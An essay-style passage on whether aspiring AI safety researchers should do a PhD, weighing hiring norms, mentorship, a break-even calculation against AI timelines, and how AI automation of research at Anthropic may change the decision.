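*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany, lists "I need a PhD to become a researcher" among the bad reasons for doing one. It calls machine learning and AI safety "very non-credentialist" and says employers care whether applicants can show good work. Its examples are Nanda and the lead of Anthropic's interpretability team, neither of whom has a graduate degree. Two people in one young subfield are weak evidence about everyone else, but the 2026 postings support the essay's broader claim, at least for safety jobs at the three companies.

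Other employers can be stricter. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a forum post from late 2024, says that "the world is credentialist" and gives government agencies as an example of organisations that may rely on a degree because they can't judge technical ability themselves. Professors also need a PhD. The essay makes similar exceptions, so the two authors disagree mainly about which employers to keep in mind.

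80,000 Hours says that many technical safety jobs, though "definitely not all", will require a PhD, which now overstates the formal barrier at these three companies. 80,000 Hours also says that getting into a top-20 machine learning PhD probably takes something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Anyone with that record already has some of the public work that hiring managers look for, and could apply for jobs and fellowships alongside PhD programs.

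### Learning to lead research

Adam Gleave, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argued for the second reason in 2024. He thinks a PhD should be the default for people who want to become research leads, but not for most people in AI safety. In his view, someone who wants to be a strong research contributor would learn faster as an engineer on a great team.

Gleave's main argument is about feedback. Testing a research idea can easily take six months, so a person working alone finds out only about twice a year whether they chose well. An experienced mentor can often tell almost at once whether an idea is promising, and explain why. A student who brings a mentor an idea every week gets far more practice, and can learn to predict what the mentor will say. Gleave advises students to do this with several good researchers. Eventually they will disagree with their advisor, which Gleave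 takes as a sign that they are becoming leads.

The other argument for a PhD is freedom. A student usually has funding for three to five years and, with a hands-off advisor, can work on almost anything. Gleave thinks that is long enough to try at least two ambitious research agendas, though many students waste the chance on safe, incremental work.

Independent researchers are free to set their own research agenda but usually lack a mentor. Engineers at a company have experienced colleagues, but their managers often set the agenda. Gleave recommends a year or two of engineering even to some people who plan on a PhD, but doubts that engineering teaches most people to develop their own agenda. Like Shah, he notes that most leads seem to have PhDs, but the people most likely to become leads may also be the most likely to start a PhD.

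Some readers disputed how much a PhD teaches. One with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience guessed that students spend less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes. Another thought five years as a research engineer would teach research skills at least as well as most PhDs.

Apart from degree requirements, hiring norms matter to this decision because they can affect how much research practice engineers get on the job. Google DeepMind's safety team now treats engineers and scientists as one role. If its engineers can propose projects and get criticism from senior colleagues, they get much of the practice that Gleave thought they would miss. Whether they can depends on the manager, so an applicant would have to ask.

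Nanda thinks that trying to get a PhD would have made his career far less successful, though he admits that not having one biases him. In his 2025 career advice, he wrote that a PhD is often a bad idea because the same four to six years could go into relevant work at an industry lab, the pay is generally terrible, and pressure to publish discourages students from admitting the limits of their results. He still thinks a PhD is right for some people, and that it is a great place to learn to set a research agenda and one of the few places to spend years on a niche topic that no company would fund.

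Gleave and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. Nanda says that working with a better researcher matters most, and that supervisors and managers differ from one another more than academia differs from industry. Gleave says that an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit would probably be better than a PhD in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety. They differ mostly on how easily people can find good mentoring outside a PhD. Programmes such as MATS provide weekly mentoring, but only for months, and Gleave thinks research leads typically need around five years to develop.

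### Poor advisors, mental health and irrelevant research

One critic of Gleave's post wrote that many PhDs teach bad methods, reward obscure writing and sometimes give students an incentive to commit fraud. The critic thought almost any other job would be better preparation unless the advisor did honest, high-quality work. Gleave sympathised with much of this and told applicants to study an advisor's research and ask the students hard questions before accepting a place. But he thought students learn basics such as running a proper baseline even without a stellar advisor, and also learn from lab mates, postdocs and reviewers. Most people he had seen work under flawed advisors turned out fine, though he conceded that universities might have admitted people who would have done well anyway.

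Gleave's reply on mental health is less convincing. He agrees that graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad, but suspects that independent researchers and staff at some alignment nonprofits may do just as badly, because open-ended research is hard on people. He also says that mental health is often better in structured jobs, which concedes the objection for someone whose alternative is a job on a well-run team.

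Gleave acknowledges that a PhD does very little to help students judge whether a project's result would matter for safety, though it trains them to predict whether the project will work. He suggests making up for this with safety workshops, internships on safety teams and time at a hub with other safety researchers.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* questions whether academics can see the important problems from a university. Company researchers hear about safety failures as they happen and can put a fix into use, while most academic papers, it argues, have no effect on the world. Students also lack computing power and full access to the best models. A reply under the essay called the shortage of computing power "a medium-sized deal". Students can test many ideas on small models, and interpretability and red-teaming need less computing power than training a frontier model, but the commenter had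 regularly dropped ideas for lack of it.

### What five years cost

This illustrative calculation uses invented assumptions. Suppose a researcher who skips the PhD produces one unit of useful safety research a year until human research stops mattering, because of a catastrophe or because AI does it better. A PhD takes five years and multiplies the researcher's later output by *m*. How large must *m* be for the PhD to break even?

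If useful research time ends in exactly 10 years, the researcher without a PhD produces 10 units. The one who does a PhD has five years left after graduating, so *m* must be 2 to match that. If research during the PhD is worth half as much as research outside it, the student produces 2.5 units by graduation, and the required *m* falls to 1.5.

Now suppose that the end comes at random, with the same risk every year and a half-life of 10 years, so that there is a 50% chance it comes within 10 years. The chance that it hasn't come by graduation is 2^(−5/10), or about 71%. Since the yearly risk never changes, a graduate who gets that far can expect as much time ahead as they had at the start. Breaking even therefore takes an *m* of 1/0.71, or 2^(5/10), which is about 1.4. For a half-life of *h* years, and PhD research worth a share *c* of research outside, the formula is:

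m = c + (1 − c) × 2^(5/h)

| When useful research time ends | *m* if PhD research is worth nothing | *m* if it is worth half |
|---|---|---|
| In exactly 10 years | 2 | 1.5 |
| At random, half-life of 10 years | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| At random, half-life of 5 years | 2 | 1.5 |
| At random, half-life of 2 years | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| At some point in the next 10 years, all dates equally likely | 4 | 2.5 |

These figures help in judging a disagreement under Gleave's post. Gleave had written that becoming a lead looks unattractive if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, is likely within five years, but that a 10-year timeframe would still leave about five years to contribute. A reader objected that AI arriving "within 10 years" might arrive next year, so, depending on the odds for each year, people should start research as soon as possible. Someone else answered that research doesn't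 have to be useful in every future, and that a PhD that tripled the quality of someone's work could be worth half their time.

The reader was right about the wording, but correcting it can strengthen or weaken the case for a PhD. With a half-life of 10 years, one of the reader's examples, a PhD is easier to justify than with a fixed date, because the average wait is about 14 years and the actual wait could be much longer. If AI is certain to arrive within 10 years and every date is equally likely, *m* has to be 4, so tripling is not enough unless the PhD research is itself useful. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence for the tripling. The comparison is also with what the same person would have become after five years in a job, so even an *m* of 1.4 is harder to reach than it sounds.

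80,000 Hours advises that whether to do a PhD "doesn't depend (much) on timelines". It thinks that personal fit probably matters more than the delay, and that a student with a good mentor and topic can do useful work from early on. It also argues that uncertainty about dates reduces the expected loss from waiting, which is true if the average date stays the same. For example, if the time for useful work ends in exactly five years, a five-year PhD leaves no time afterwards. If the end is equally likely to come at any point in the next 10 years, the average date is the same, but the PhD leaves an average of 1.25 years.

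The advice is convincing when *m* only needs to be 1.2 or 1.4, since a good advisor could plausibly make that much difference, but unconvincing when it needs to be 5.7. 80,000 Hours was considering AI that could transform society by the end of the 2030s, so readers who expect it much sooner can't simply adopt the conclusion.

### Applying without committing

The calculation also assumes that students stay for all five years. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues that junior safety researchers without firm plans should apply, though it takes no strong position on whether people with other good options should do a PhD. Applying takes a few days to a few weeks, and fees are around $80 per programme. Many deadlines fall in mid-December for a start the following September, so applicants have most of a year to find something better. Someone who applies in December 2026 would start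 in autumn 2027 and finish five years later, in 2032.

PhD students could also leave early. Nanda recommends that they look seriously at other opportunities at least every six months and apply for some of them. He says they can often take a year's leave. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* is by someone who had decided before starting to reassess later, did so, and was glad to have quit. But the writer also knows students who should leave and don't, partly because it feels like failure. The post from 2024 warns that quitting may upset an advisor and indirectly harm the safety community.

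Looser hiring probably changes the decision most by making it less risky to start a PhD and leave early. A student who leaves after two years doesn't have the doctorate they enrolled to get, which rules them out at a company that requires one. If the company accepts equivalent experience, they can apply with two years of papers and a reference, and they lose little by not finishing.

The case for applying is strongest for people without a good job offer. The essay's author agrees that a PhD can be reasonable for them, and that visa rules may make several years of stable employment more attractive. The author adds that a safety-minded student may take a university place from someone with no interest in safety, while a safety organisation would probably have hired another safety researcher instead. A reader of the essay called a PhD the easiest research funding available to anyone without a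 PhD.

### When AI does more of the research

Most of this advice predates a sharp rise in how much research AI does. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The estimate is for August 2026, and the figure for February was under 1% (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of the tasks measured. Anthropic drew up a list of kinds of work from about 15,000 sampled tasks, and Claude models investigated and rated how automated each kind was. The percentage therefore depends on an AI's judgement of AI's contribution.

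METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance, as Lorica recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Depending on the method, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

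Faster progress could leave a prospective student less time to use the training. Jack Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, told Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 an AI system would more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself without help. If the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Even odds by the end of 2028 roughly match the table's two-year half-life, at which a graduate would need to be 5.7 times as productive to make up for the delay. That figure could be far too high, because people may still have useful safety research to do after AI can build its own successor.

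The opposing argument is that a PhD teaches the skills AI is worst at. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that people still have an advantage, "for now", in choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Gleave describes a research lead in similar terms. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. When agents can do that much of the work, skill at choosing problems matters more.

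Models may acquire research taste before 2032. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This was not a fair contest, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people chose badly and another Claude model judged the answers. But the models' score rose 13 percentage points in five months. Anthropic thinks research taste "might be just another AI capability", one that models lack for a while and then acquire.

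Automation also affects the alternatives to a PhD. Junior positions are a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hiring, so Gleave's advice to start as an engineer may be harder to follow. Someone who can't get an engineering job has to compare a PhD with working alone, which makes the PhD look better. But if agents can run in a week an experiment that used to take six months, people outside universities can find out much sooner whether their ideas work, and a mentor's quick verdict is less of an advantage.

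On balance, automation probably weakens the case for spending several years on unrelated research in order to do safety work later. It weakens the case less for a PhD in which the student works on safety from the first year, has an advisor with time for them, and is willing to leave the program.

### Whether hiring norms change what people decide

The evidence here is advice and anecdote, not survey data. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* lists the belief that researchers need the degree, presumably because some students hold it, but doesn't say how many do or whether any changed their plans after learning otherwise. A commenter on Gleave's post said that almost everyone they knew who didn't want a PhD had personal reasons or expected powerful AI soon.

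One reader of *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* publicly changed their mind about applying, without mentioning what employers require. They had assumed that PhDs took too long and gave too little access to computing power, but the reminder that students can leave persuaded them that applying was worthwhile. After Nanda and others assured them that two weeks was enough time to apply, they asked three people for reference letters, and two soon agreed.
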